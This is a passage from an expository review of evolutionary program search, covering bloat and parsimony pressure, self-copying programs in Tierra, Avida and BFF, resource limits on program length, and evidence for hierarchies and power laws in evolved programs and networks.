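The usual remedies are a limit on size or depth, or parsimony pressure. Limits take effect early. Langdon predicted from the growth rates that a common depth limit of 17 levels would affect a population from about generation 12, and it did. The simplest parsimony pressure selects the smaller of two trees when their scores are equal. Smaller trees then become parents more often than equally good larger ones, which makes the covariance in the size equation negative.

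Proofs about the effect on search time exist mainly for very simple searches. Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, study a search with a single tree. Each step inserts, deletes or replaces a random leaf, sometimes several times over, and keeps the new tree if it is no worse than the old one. The leaves are variables x1 to xn and their negations, and the score depends only on the list of leaves from left to right:

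- In ORDER, a variable counts if it appears in the list before its negation does.
- In MAJORITY, a variable counts if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation.

For the list NOT x1, x1, x2, x3, NOT x3, NOT x3, ORDER counts x2 and x3, while MAJORITY counts x1 and x2. Nobody runs these trees as programs, but Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019) explain in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* that ORDER models conditional code, where one element can prevent another from running, and MAJORITY models programs that add up many contributions.

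The table gives the expected number of steps until every variable counts, up to constant factors. T_init is the number of leaves at the start, and T_max is the size of the largest tree during the search.

| Problem | Without parsimony pressure | With parsimony pressure |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | at most n × T_max | T_init + n log n |
| MAJORITY | at least T_init + n log n, at most T_init log T_init + n (log n)³ | T_init + n log n |

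With parsimony pressure, the search rejects any step that makes the tree larger without raising the score, so useless leaves can enter only in a step that also improves the score. Removing the useless leaves from the initial tree takes time proportional to T_init. Finding all n variables takes about n log n steps, because the last few missing ones take on the order of n steps each.

Without parsimony pressure, the bound for ORDER depends on how large the tree gets, and nobody has proved a limit on its size. For MAJORITY, Doerr and colleagues proved that the tree can't grow enough to stop the search from succeeding. The remaining gap is a factor of (log n)², which is about 48 for 1,000 variables.

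It is therefore unclear how much time parsimony pressure saves. With only one variable and a large initial tree, it provably saves time, because the search needs at least T_init log T_init steps without it. Lissovoi and Oliveto list the general case for MAJORITY as an open problem. Experiments by other researchers suggest that the search may take equally long with and without parsimony pressure, up to a constant factor.

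Preferring the shorter tree can also make a task impossible. Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*, changed MAJORITY so that a variable counts only if it appears at least c more times than its negation. Suppose c is 2 and x5 is missing from the tree. Adding one x5 makes the tree longer without raising the score, so the search rejects it and can't add a second. The search could instead change a useless leaf into x5, but if the tree starts with fewer leaves than there are variables, it will never have enough leaves for all of them. Kötzing and colleagues prove that a search that makes one change per step will then never succeed.

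The difficulty is the coupling width, since the score improves only after two changes have both been made. Without parsimony pressure, the search can make them one at a time because it accepts neutral changes. In experiments by Kötzing and colleagues, this search solved the task efficiently. Lissovoi and Oliveto describe that result as proven, but the original paper supports it only with experiments.

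In another variant, bloat can keep the search from completing the task. A variable counts only if at least two-thirds of its leaves are positive (x5 rather than NOT x5), and larger surpluses of positive leaves earn a bonus. A surplus of one earns 1.5 points, a surplus of two earns 1.75, and further copies bring the total closer to 2. The bonus keeps the tree growing, and variables that don't yet count collect positive and negative leaves in roughly equal numbers. A two-thirds positive majority is common among three leaves but extremely unlikely among 300. Kötzing and colleagues prove that without parsimony pressure, a fixed fraction of the variables will almost certainly never count. With it, the search removes the useless leaves and almost certainly gets every variable to count.

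Neither version of this simple search can therefore solve both tasks. Kötzing and colleagues found that a search with a population can solve both if it joins two whole trees and then trims the result under parsimony pressure. The joined tree keeps the variables that count in either parent, so a program can become longer and better in a single step.

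## What limits on memory and running time select for

In ordinary genetic programming, the system copies the programs, so a long program spreads as easily as a short one unless the experimenter adds a length penalty. But when programs have to copy themselves on a machine with limited memory and processor time, a long program takes longer to copy, and shorter rivals can fill the memory first. Ruffini's fifth claim, that scarce memory, energy and time favor simple programs, depends on pressures like this one.

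### Why a shorter program spreads faster

Suppose two programs do nothing but copy themselves, one instruction at a time. One has 80 instructions and the other has 40, and every copy of either program gets the same amount of processor time. The shorter program then makes two rounds of copies while the longer one makes one. Starting from a single copy of each, their numbers grow as follows:

| Copying periods of the longer program | Copies with 80 instructions | Copies with 40 instructions | Share of the longer program |
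|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

A memory of 60,000 instructions would fill up during the sixth period. If the machine then deleted programs at random to make room, the shares would still change the same way on average. After ten periods the memory would hold about 1,500 programs, and only one or two of them would be long.

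The shorter program has an advantage only because this machine gives each program equal processor time. No part of the machine measures length or favors short programs. If each program got processor time in proportion to its length, both would copy at the same rate.

### Tierra

Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor, and put one copy in the memory. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves a block of that size and copies itself into it. Each program has its own simulated processor. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make errors. Random bit flips introduce variation.

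A single flipped bit can produce a much shorter program. The ancestor marks its important places with short patterns of instructions that do nothing else. One flip turns the marker for the copying procedure into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying procedure.

These 45-instruction programs can't copy themselves alone, but Tierra lets a program run its neighbors' code. They use the copying procedure of a nearby 80-instruction program, so Ray calls them parasites. Where selection favors small size, they spread faster than the ancestor until intact programs become scarce. Most parasites then have no copying procedure within reach and die off, and the intact programs recover.

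Other programs evolved that exploited the parasites and drove them to extinction. Their descendants included a 61-instruction program that could copy itself only beside a similar program, because each relied on its neighbor to pass control back to it. Ray thinks this dependence evolved because it allowed programs to be shorter.

Programs that could copy themselves independently also became shorter. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that the shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor cycles, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor, which needed 839. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of 3.6, and the rest comes from spending fewer cycles on each instruction copied. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, even when they ran much longer, so selection for short programs didn't reliably find the shortest one.

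In one long run, programs evolved a faster way to copy that takes more code. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, updates its counters, checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the start. The check and the jump are overhead. A 36-instruction program had an unrolled loop, which copied and counted three times in each pass, so it needed only one check and one jump for every three instructions copied.

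The unrolled loop copies three instructions in 18 cycles, or six cycles per instruction, compared with ten for the ancestor. The 22-instruction program also takes six, so the unrolled loop by itself doesn't make the longer program faster. But the longer program also spent three of the 18 cycles on a trick that doubled its share of processor time. Copying its 36 instructions takes 216 cycles, which at double the usual share is equivalent to 108, while the 22-instruction program needs 132. By this estimate the longer program would copy itself sooner, although the calculation leaves out the work outside the copying loop and Ray doesn't report a contest between them.

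He did run other programs against each other with mutation switched off. A 79-instruction program eliminated a 93-instruction one after about six million executed instructions. The same program eliminated an 89-instruction one in under a million, because the 89-instruction program executed about 40% more instructions than normal to copy itself. In these two contests, the number of instructions a program executed to copy itself mattered more than its length.

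How Tierra divides processor time determines whether programs shrink. Equal time slices favor short programs. When Ray made the slices proportional to length, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. When he gave long programs more than a proportional share, one run produced programs of over 23,000 instructions.

Memory was limited in these runs too, but a large program usually wasn't the one deleted to make room for its offspring. The system deleted whichever program was next in line. Scarce memory favors short programs only if using more of it reduces a program's own chances of copying itself.

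Copying errors can also limit length. Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray suspects that programs of that length could no longer produce accurate copies. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* reports shorter programs at higher mutation rates in a related system.

### RNA that only has to be copied

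Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) had already seen the same kind of shrinkage in a test tube, which they reported in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They mixed RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with raw materials and replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube and let copying continue. They repeated this 74 times, gradually shortening the interval to five minutes to favor the molecules that finished copying first.

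The RNA shrank in steps and had lost 83% of its length by the 74th transfer, going from 4,200 bases to about 700, according to the Linda Hall Library. The final molecule multiplied 15 times as fast as the original. Its shorter length accounts for about a sixfold increase. The rest came from a better match with the enzyme, which produced RNA 2.6 times as quickly from the new molecule.

The RNA lost the ability to make a virus. In a cell, Qβ needs instructions for its protein coat and for part of the replicase. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the replicase and the RNA needed no coat, so those instructions only slowed copying. Infectious RNA stopped appearing after the fourth transfer. In an earlier experiment, in 1965, Spiegelman's RNA could still produce virus after fifteen transfers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster,"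 1961-1969*, so repeated copying alone does not explain the loss.

The final molecule kept what the enzyme needs to recognize and copy it, which random fragments of the RNA lack, and lost most of the rest. It was therefore not a more compact program for the same function. Tierra's parasites kept the code for measuring themselves and lost the code for copying. Their ancestor had no other function to lose, because Ray designed it only to replicate. When resources are limited, programs can lose any function that doesn't improve their chances of being copied.

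### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray started Tierra with a working self-copying program, so it can't show whether limits also affect which self-copying programs first appear. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The system repeatedly joins two programs, runs the result for a limited number of steps and splits it again. Programs can overwrite themselves and each other, and the system doesn't score them. Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs.

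In another version of the experiment, all the code sits on one tape of 65,536 bytes and execution starts at random places. The programs that spread there typically had a long stretch of useless code followed by a short copying loop, in one case only seven instructions long. Starting in the middle of a loop usually causes an error, so the useless code probably helps by giving execution a safe place to begin. It also takes time to copy, which reduces the number of copies a program can make. The limit on processor time did not eliminate the useless code, apparently because the protection outweighed the lost copies.

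Self-copying programs that arise by chance tend to be short, but more because long ones are rare than because of the machine's limits on memory and running time. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copying program the researchers could write has 60 bytes, and none appeared in billions of executions. None appeared in a modified language either, although 25 bytes were enough there. If all 25 bytes had to be right, a random string of that length would match with a probability of about 1 in 10^60. But when the researchers inserted a self-copying program in either language, it often took over, so the machine's limits don't explain why none arose by chance.

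Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, with random starting code and mutation playing a smaller part. In a follow-up paper, *BFF*, an overlapping team (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) disputes that this is an especially good way to find them. The team tested programs for self-copying directly instead of waiting for self-copying programs to take over. The table shows the average number of programs tested with each method before one copied itself.

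| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, about half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 also made more likely | 94,000 |

Most byte values are not instructions, so programs made of uniformly random bytes contain little working code. Correcting for this made random drawing about ten times as fast as interaction. The byte 64 helps because it can set the distance between the reading and writing positions to exactly one program length. This builds knowledge of the task into the search, as the choice of language does in Levin search. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had earlier found self-copying Lisp programs by random search and then improved them with genetic programming.

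A self-copying program still has to interact with other programs to spread, since it copies itself by overwriting them. But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one working copy into a random population, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Another program can destroy it before it has made enough copies.

### When selection is too weak to remove code

Chance can also keep useless code in a population. Suppose programs with an extra piece of code leave a fraction s fewer offspring per generation than their rivals. Selection then needs on the order of 1/s generations to change the code's share by much. But some programs leave more offspring than others by chance, and in a population of N, this alone can spread a variant to every member in on the order of N generations. Selection can reliably remove the code only if it works faster than this, so s must be well above 1/N.

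N here is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which luck would have the same influence as in the real one. It is often much smaller than the number of individuals. For an asexual population, a standard approximation compares how often a slightly harmful change takes over with how often a harmless one does:

relative frequency = 2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1).

If useless code lowers fitness by 0.1% per generation, it spreads through an entire population of 100 programs 90% as often as a harmless change would. In a population of 1,000, it spreads 31% as often. In a population of 10,000, it spreads about four times for every 100 million times a harmless change would. Selection therefore has little effect on the code in the smallest population, while the code is nearly certain to disappear from the largest.

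Whether selection can remove a useless instruction also depends on the program's length. If copying time is proportional to length, adding one useless instruction to a program of L instructions reduces its fitness by about 0.7/L per generation. For the Tierran ancestor, this is about 0.9%. The memory held around 375 such programs, which puts the threshold near 0.3% if the effective population size was close to that. Selection should then be able to remove single instructions, though in Ray's contests programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle. In a program of a million instructions, one useless instruction reduces fitness by less than one part in a million. In a population of ordinary size, selection for faster copying alone could not remove it.

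Michael Lynch, a population geneticist, applies this reasoning to living things. A cell uses energy to copy and maintain extra DNA, and he compares this energy, as a fraction of all the energy the cell uses, with 1/N. Bacteria use little energy and have enormous populations, so even a short useless stretch of DNA can take a large enough fraction for selection to remove it. Animals and plants have larger cells and smaller populations, so they can accumulate a lot of DNA that does little or nothing.

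Experiments with digital organisms only partly fit the prediction that larger populations have shorter genomes. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) evolved self-copying programs in populations of 10 to 10,000. Small and large populations both tended to evolve longer programs than mid-sized populations did. In small populations, slightly harmful insertions spread by chance. Large populations produced enough variants to include rare useful insertions, which spread by selection.

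*Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* supports the second route. It found that insertions were more beneficial than deletions and that new functions followed the insertions. Strong selection therefore doesn't always shorten programs. It removes code that lowers fitness on balance, but it also keeps additions that raise it.

### A time limit that favors longer programs

In all these cases, length counts against a program because something has to copy it. When a program computes an answer, the number of steps it executes counts against it, and a longer program may need far fewer steps. In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved programs that find a given number in a list. They supplied a loop, and the code that runs on each pass had to evolve. For a list of n numbers, they allowed either n passes or log2(n) passes, rounded up, so a program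 searching 1,000 numbers got either 1,000 passes or 10.

With n passes, 46 of 50 runs found a correct program. One of them looks at the numbers in turn and stops moving when it finds the right one:

```
if list[INDEX] = KEY: set an unused variable
else: INDEX = number of the current pass
```

A program limited to log2(n) passes cannot look at every number. The lists in this version were sorted, so a program could use binary search, which checks the middle number, determines which half must contain the target and repeats the process on that half. Evolution found a correct program in 35 of 50 runs. The available instructions included one for calculating the midpoint. When the researchers removed it, programs had to calculate the midpoint with arithmetic, and the number of successful runs fell to 12.

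The score helped because it measured how far the program's answer was from the correct position, with a bonus for exact answers. A program that narrowed the search to roughly the right place therefore scored better than one that answered at random.

The correct programs averaged 38 nodes with the looser limit and 116 with the tighter one. Part of this difference is probably bloat, since the researchers didn't penalize length and the harder task took more generations. But the tighter limit also required a longer method. The simple search above has eight nodes, including two for the useless assignment, while one of the evolved binary searches still had 14 after Wolfson and colleagues simplified it by hand from 50. For a list of 5,000 numbers, the binary search needs 13 passes and the simple search needs up to 5,000.

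The experiment changed the lists as well as the limit, so it doesn't measure the effect of the limit alone. But the simple search would also work on sorted lists if the shorter time limit didn't rule it out. A limit on program size could have ruled out binary search instead.

Ruffini's fifth claim therefore needs to specify which resource is limited and how its use counts against a program. Levin search penalizes both length and running time, with a fixed trade-off between them. Tierra with equal time slices penalizes the work of copying, which usually favors short programs but can also favor an unrolled loop. A limit on the number of passes doesn't penalize length, so evolution can meet it with a program that is longer, full of useless code and much faster.

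## Building programs from smaller parts: hierarchies and power laws

A search can reach a large program if it can find it in parts. Suppose a task needs one particular program of 12 instructions in the 200-instruction language of Hu and colleagues. If the score stays the same until all 12 instructions are right, the search may have to test 200^12, or about 4 × 10^27, programs. If the score also rises when either half of the program is right, the search can look for one half at a time, which takes at most 2 × 200^6, or about 1.3 × 10^14, tests. That is about 32 trillion times fewer. The program still has 12 instructions, but its coupling width has fallen from 12 to 6.

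The search can also save each finished half as a new instruction, which gives the language 202 instructions. This helps only with later tasks. If a later task needs four of these halves in some order, the program takes 24 of the original instructions, and there are 1.7 × 10^55 programs of that length. In the extended language it takes four instructions, and there are only 1.7 billion programs of that length. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver gained in a similar way when it reused an earlier solution to solve the Towers of Hanoi.

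Saved routines help only if later tasks need them, because every new instruction adds to the number of possible programs. Adding 1,000 saved routines to a language with 200 instructions makes a six-instruction program that uses none of the routines about 47,000 times harder to find.

*Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* shows how much the right instructions can help. One language had a built-in loop and an instruction that swaps two numbers if they are out of order, so a sorting program could be three instructions long. Evolution found a working one in a median of 242 generations. In another language, programs had to build the loop and the conditional swap from simpler instructions, and a sorting program written by hand took 12 instructions. Evolution needed 34,934 generations there, 144 times as many. The evolving programs were also longer in the second language (30 instructions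 instead of five), which may explain part of the difference.

The same paper covered tasks with n parts that could evolve independently. The number of generations needed grew roughly as n × ln(n), so going from 10 parts to 100 would take about 20 times as many generations.

### Simon's watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon made this argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), long before genetic programming existed. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart completely. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

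Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted by a call each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a whole watch without a call in only about 43 of every million attempts. Hora finishes a unit without a call about 90% of the time, but he needs 111 units per watch. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

This is about twice too high, because Simon counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts use all ten. If p is the chance of a call, the average number of parts a watchmaker must handle to add n in a row without a call is

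(1/(1 − p)^n − 1) / p.

This gives 2.3 million parts for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. The ratio depends heavily on p. With a 0.1% chance of a call it is only 1.5, and with no calls Tempus is faster, because Hora also has to join his units together.

Simon says that one can't take the number seriously. He concludes that the time needed to evolve something complex depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are and how they are distributed. In a program search, an unfinished program is stable if its score is good enough for selection to keep it.

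Simon's watchmakers already know how to make a watch, so their problem is much easier than a search. Each additional part makes Tempus about 1% slower, whereas each additional instruction multiplies the number of candidate programs by 200.

### Rewarding simpler functions in Avida

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested whether evolution needs intermediate stages. They used Avida, a system of self-copying programs similar to Tierra. Avida has 26 instructions, only one of which, NAND, performs a logic operation. Of the ancestral program's 50 instructions, 15 copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. Each population had 3,600 programs.

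Programs could get extra processor time by computing logic functions of one or two 32-bit inputs. The hardest function was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever the two inputs have the same bit. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions. Computing EQU multiplied a program's processor time by 32. Eight simpler functions, which take one to four NANDs, multiplied it by between 2 and 16.

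| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. Their programs were shorter and copied themselves faster.

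No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The researchers tried all 36 ways of removing the rewards for one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance.

Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage in detail. Its first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions, and EQU needed 35 of them. Replacing any one of those 35 with an instruction that does nothing destroyed EQU. Of the 35, 22 also served simpler functions. This program differed from its parent by a single mutation, so most of what it needed was already there. The mutation just before that one had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed it in the program that computed EQU, EQU disappeared.

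The programs that evolved this way were not especially compact. In the 23 populations, the first programs to compute EQU were between 49 and 356 instructions long. A median of 28 instructions were essential for EQU, compared with 19 in the handwritten program. The true number may be higher because some programs contained backup code. Avida gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, so length was not much of a disadvantage.

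Lenski and colleagues rewarded the stepping stones to EQU, so one could object that they arranged the result. They answer that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer for biology, but the experiment doesn't show how often program search tasks provide such stages when nobody has put them there.

### A growing library of circuits

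In Avida, mutations that add a new function often damage old ones because functions share instructions. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 also removed at least one simpler function. Arthur and Polak avoid this problem in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004) by saving useful results separately. They wanted to model how technology develops, but their system is also a program search with a library.

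The programs are logic circuits. The search starts with a NAND gate and a list of goals, such as NOT, OR, a full adder (which adds two bits and a carry) and adders for numbers of up to eight bits. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw up to 12 components at random from the basic gate and the saved circuits, and wire them together at random.
2. Compare the new circuit's outputs with the goals.
3. Save the circuit as a component if it comes closer to a goal than any saved circuit, or if it computes the same function as a saved circuit at a lower cost.
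4. If it improves on a saved circuit, put it in that circuit's place wherever other circuits use it.

About half of the draws come from the NAND gate and the circuits that meet a goal exactly. This keeps the best parts from getting lost among the many partial solutions in the library.

The search built circuits that add 4-bit numbers within 250,000 steps in some runs, but took more than 675,000 steps in others. When Arthur and Polak limited the goals to those they thought useful for addition, and added the harder ones after the search had met the easier ones, it built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. When they removed the full adder from these goals, the search didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

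Arthur and Polak point out that the 8-bit adder is one of more than 10^177,554 functions with 16 inputs and nine outputs. That number makes the result look more surprising than it is, because random circuits favor simple functions, and the adder is simple enough that a short rule, repeated for each bit, produces its whole table of outputs. The search often failed when its goals were random tables. It also did worse when random tables of the same size replaced the intermediate goals. A library of parts therefore helps most with simple functions, where the same parts can be reused.

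The library can still contain waste. In one run, a 4-bit adder contained a complete 3-bit adder that wasn't connected to anything. Parts like this usually disappeared later because the search prefers smaller circuits, a form of parsimony pressure. But the search measures the size of a saved circuit by the number of its components, however many gates those contain. A circuit made from three saved parts, each with five gates, counts as 15 when it is new and only 3 after the search has saved it. The preference for smaller circuits may therefore do little to limit the total number of gates.

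Arthur and Polak's method can also build on parts that are wrong. One 2-bit adder started as a circuit that got two of the three output bits right. The search saved it because nothing else came closer, then added components to correct the third. Schmidhuber's solver had patched its earlier programs in much the same way before it found the short general one.

### Long plateaus and sudden steps

A search that builds on its own results tends to progress in bursts. Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, ran a modified version of Arthur and Polak's program 20 times, with 16 goals and a limit of 100,000 rounds. New kinds of circuit appeared in quick succession for a while and then hardly at all, and this pattern repeated in every run. Probably, once the search has found a useful part such as OR, it soon finds the circuits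 that are easy to build from it, and then finds little more until it reaches the next useful part. Suyama and Sato proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they say the shape of the curve is still open to debate.

In another experiment, several searches ran side by side and shared a library. None of the 20 single searches met all 16 goals, but all 20 runs with eight searches at once did, after 37,000 to 77,000 rounds. But these runs produced eight circuits per round instead of one, and the number of new kinds of circuit grew less than eight times as fast.

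*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) models a different pattern, in which the number of items grows slowly for a long time and then explodes. New items combine features of existing ones, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. In Suyama and Sato's runs, by contrast, each burst of growth ended because most of the possible combinations didn't help with any of the goals.

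Plateaus also appear in evolutionary searches that have no library. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, call this epochal evolution. In their account, neutral changes during a plateau spread the population over many programs with the same score. Eventually one of these programs reaches a portal, a place from which a small change leads to a higher score. Its descendants then take over, and the next plateau begins.

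They tested the theory on a task called the Royal Staircase, which rewards completed blocks of bits in order, much like Silva's block tasks. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* reports that the average score rose in clear steps early in each run. Better candidates often appeared and died out several times before one of them spread. In a companion paper's runs, published under the same main title, the steps became harder to see as the score rose.

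This is probably partly because copying errors damage finished blocks. If each bit has a 1% chance of changing, a finished block of ten bits stays intact in 90% of copies, but ten such blocks all stay intact in only 37%. Finished parts of an evolving program are therefore less secure than Hora's units, unless the search stores them separately, as Arthur and Polak's does.

A plateau is weak evidence of how close a search is to a solution. Reaching EQU required many changes that did not raise the score, but a search that is permanently stuck also makes many such changes. Without a length limit, programs can keep growing during a plateau, as Langdon's did.

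### Do power laws emerge naturally?

Ruffini writes that when small programs combine into larger ones, hierarchies and power laws "will emerge naturally". In a power law, the number of things of size k is proportional to k^(−γ) for some constant γ. If γ is 2, things ten times as large are always 100 times as rare. In a program, the things might be routines, and a routine's size might be the number of other routines that use it.

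The model he cites, by Ravasz and Barabási, is a network that grows by copying. It starts with a center and four other nodes, all linked to each other. Each step makes four copies of the whole network and links the outer nodes of the copies to the original center. The network grows from 5 nodes to 25, then 125. The center has 4 links at first, then 20, then 84, so its number of links roughly quadruples with each step.

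The copies have centers too. A network of 625 nodes has one center with 340 links, four with 84 links each, 20 with 20 and 100 with 4. Each time the number of links falls to about a quarter, the number of centers goes up about fivefold. The link counts therefore follow a power law, with γ = 1 + ln 5/ln 4, or about 2.16.

This network's hierarchy and power law both follow directly from the rule for building it. Ravasz and Barabási say they need to assume that modules combine hierarchically. The exponent, γ, also depends on the rule. In a version with random links, it changes with the fraction of new nodes that connect to the center.

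That version also uses preferential attachment, a rule by which a new link is more likely to go to a node that already has many. Two simple models show that this rule can produce a power law without any copying. In both, nodes arrive one at a time, and each links to one existing node. In one model, every existing node is equally likely to get the link, while in the other, a node with twice as many links is twice as likely to get it. The table shows how many nodes out of a million have at least a given number of links once the network is very large.

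| Links | Random choice | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 500,000 | 333,333 |
| At least 10 | 1,953 | 18,182 |
| At least 100 | none | 198 |
| At least 1,000 | none | 2 |

With random choice, half as many nodes have k + 1 links as have k, so nodes with very many links practically never occur. With preferential attachment, the number of nodes with k links falls as a power law in k, with exponent γ = 3. Both networks grow by small additions, so growth alone does not produce a power law.

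Duplication can have the same effect as preferential attachment, even though no rule favors popular nodes. Suppose a program has 1,000 routines, and the search copies one of them at random, including its calls to other routines. A routine with 50 callers has a 5% chance of gaining another, because the search may copy any of those 50, while a routine with one caller has a 0.1% chance. The effect is weaker if some of the copied calls later change or disappear. *Mean Field Analysis of Algorithms for Scale-free Networks in Molecular Biology* (2017) examines this kind of growth, called duplication-divergence, along with other algorithms.

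A routine can have many callers, though, only if several parts of the program can share it. Ordinary genetic programming doesn't allow this, because its programs are trees and each subtree has only one parent. Breeding these programs makes them larger, but it can't produce heavily used routines unless the system can save and call subprograms.

Power laws can also arise without growth. Suppose there are equally many functions with one, two, three and four spare instructions, and each spare instruction multiplies a function's redundancy by 200. Then there are as many functions with a redundancy around 200 as around 40,000 or 8 million, which is a power law with γ = 1. Czégel (2025), in *Goal Assembly as a Formalism of Evolvable Design*, suggests that hierarchies help create this spread. If a program ignores the output of a large part, everything inside that part is free to vary, so some functions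 have far more spare instructions than others. The argument is theoretical and uses toy calculations. Czégel notes that the redundancies observed in various systems follow either a power law or a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the redundancy follows a bell curve.

### How good the evidence for power laws is

Arthur and Polak counted how many other circuits directly used each saved circuit in their evolved collection. A few circuits had very many uses and most had few, which roughly fits a power law, though they say "by no means perfectly". How much the search used a circuit also depended on when it found that circuit. In one run, it happened to find implication before NOT and used implication in many other circuits, then used it less as smaller parts became available.

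The other distribution is that of the sizes of replacement cascades. When a better circuit replaces an old one, the old circuit's components may become useless. The search drops them, and then some of their own components may become useless too. Small cascades were common and large ones rare, and Arthur and Polak describe the sizes as following a power law. They take this as a sign of self-organized criticality, a state in which a system keeps itself at a point where one small change can set off a cascade of any size. But they mention that the sizes cover only a short range, because the network never had many circuits. The largest cascades were at most about a hundred times the size of the smallest.

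A power law is hard to tell from other distributions over such a short range. On a log-log plot, a power law is a straight line and a broad log-normal distribution is a curve, but the curve's slope might change only from −1 to −1.5 between sizes 1 and 100. If the largest sizes occur only once or twice, chance can easily hide that change.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) warn about this in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* and recommend statistical tests that compare a power law with the alternatives. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied such tests to nearly a thousand networks and found strong evidence for a power law in only a small minority. Arthur and Polak's plots are averages over 20 runs and don't include such a comparison, so they show that use is very uneven but not that it follows a power law.

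### Hierarchy without a purpose, or because links are costly

The evidence for hierarchy depends on how the word is defined. Simon means parts that contain smaller parts. Ravasz and Barabási look at clustering, the share of pairs of a node's neighbors that are linked to each other. In their model, the center of a five-node module has a clustering of 1, while a center with 20 links has 3/19 and one with 84 links has 3/83. Clustering falls roughly as 1/k, where k is the node's number of links, and they treat this as a sign of hierarchy in real networks. *Exact scaling properties of a hierarchical network model* cautions that a network can be highly clustered without being hierarchical.

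Corominas-Murtra, Goñi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks*, use a stricter idea of hierarchy, a pyramid in which a few elements control many. They measured 125 real networks, including software and electronic circuits, in three ways:

- Orderability is the share of nodes that are not part of any loop.
- Feedforwardness is lower when there are large loops, especially near the top of the network.
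- Treeness compares the number of choices on the way down through the network with the number on the way back up. A perfect pyramid scores 1 and an inverted one scores −1.

Software and electronic circuits had almost no loops, but they were not pyramids. The circuits had a treeness between −0.2 and 0.2, and software was slightly on the negative side. Random networks with few links score about the same on these measures. Most of the other networks also fell within the range of random ones, with gene regulation and food webs the main exceptions. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues conclude that hierarchical order may often be a by-product of random variation. This partly supports Ruffini, since some order appears without anyone selecting for it, but no more than would be expected in a random network. The measures also don't reflect what the parts do, so a program made of well-designed routines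 could score the same as a random one.

Another possible cause of hierarchy is a penalty on connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) proposed it in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* as an explanation for modules, groups of nodes with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. Mengistu and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to hierarchy. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes their experiments, in which neural networks evolved to solve logic problems made up of smaller problems. Networks selected only for performance were neither hierarchical nor modular. Adding a penalty on connections produced networks that were both, solved more of the smaller problems and adapted to new tasks faster.

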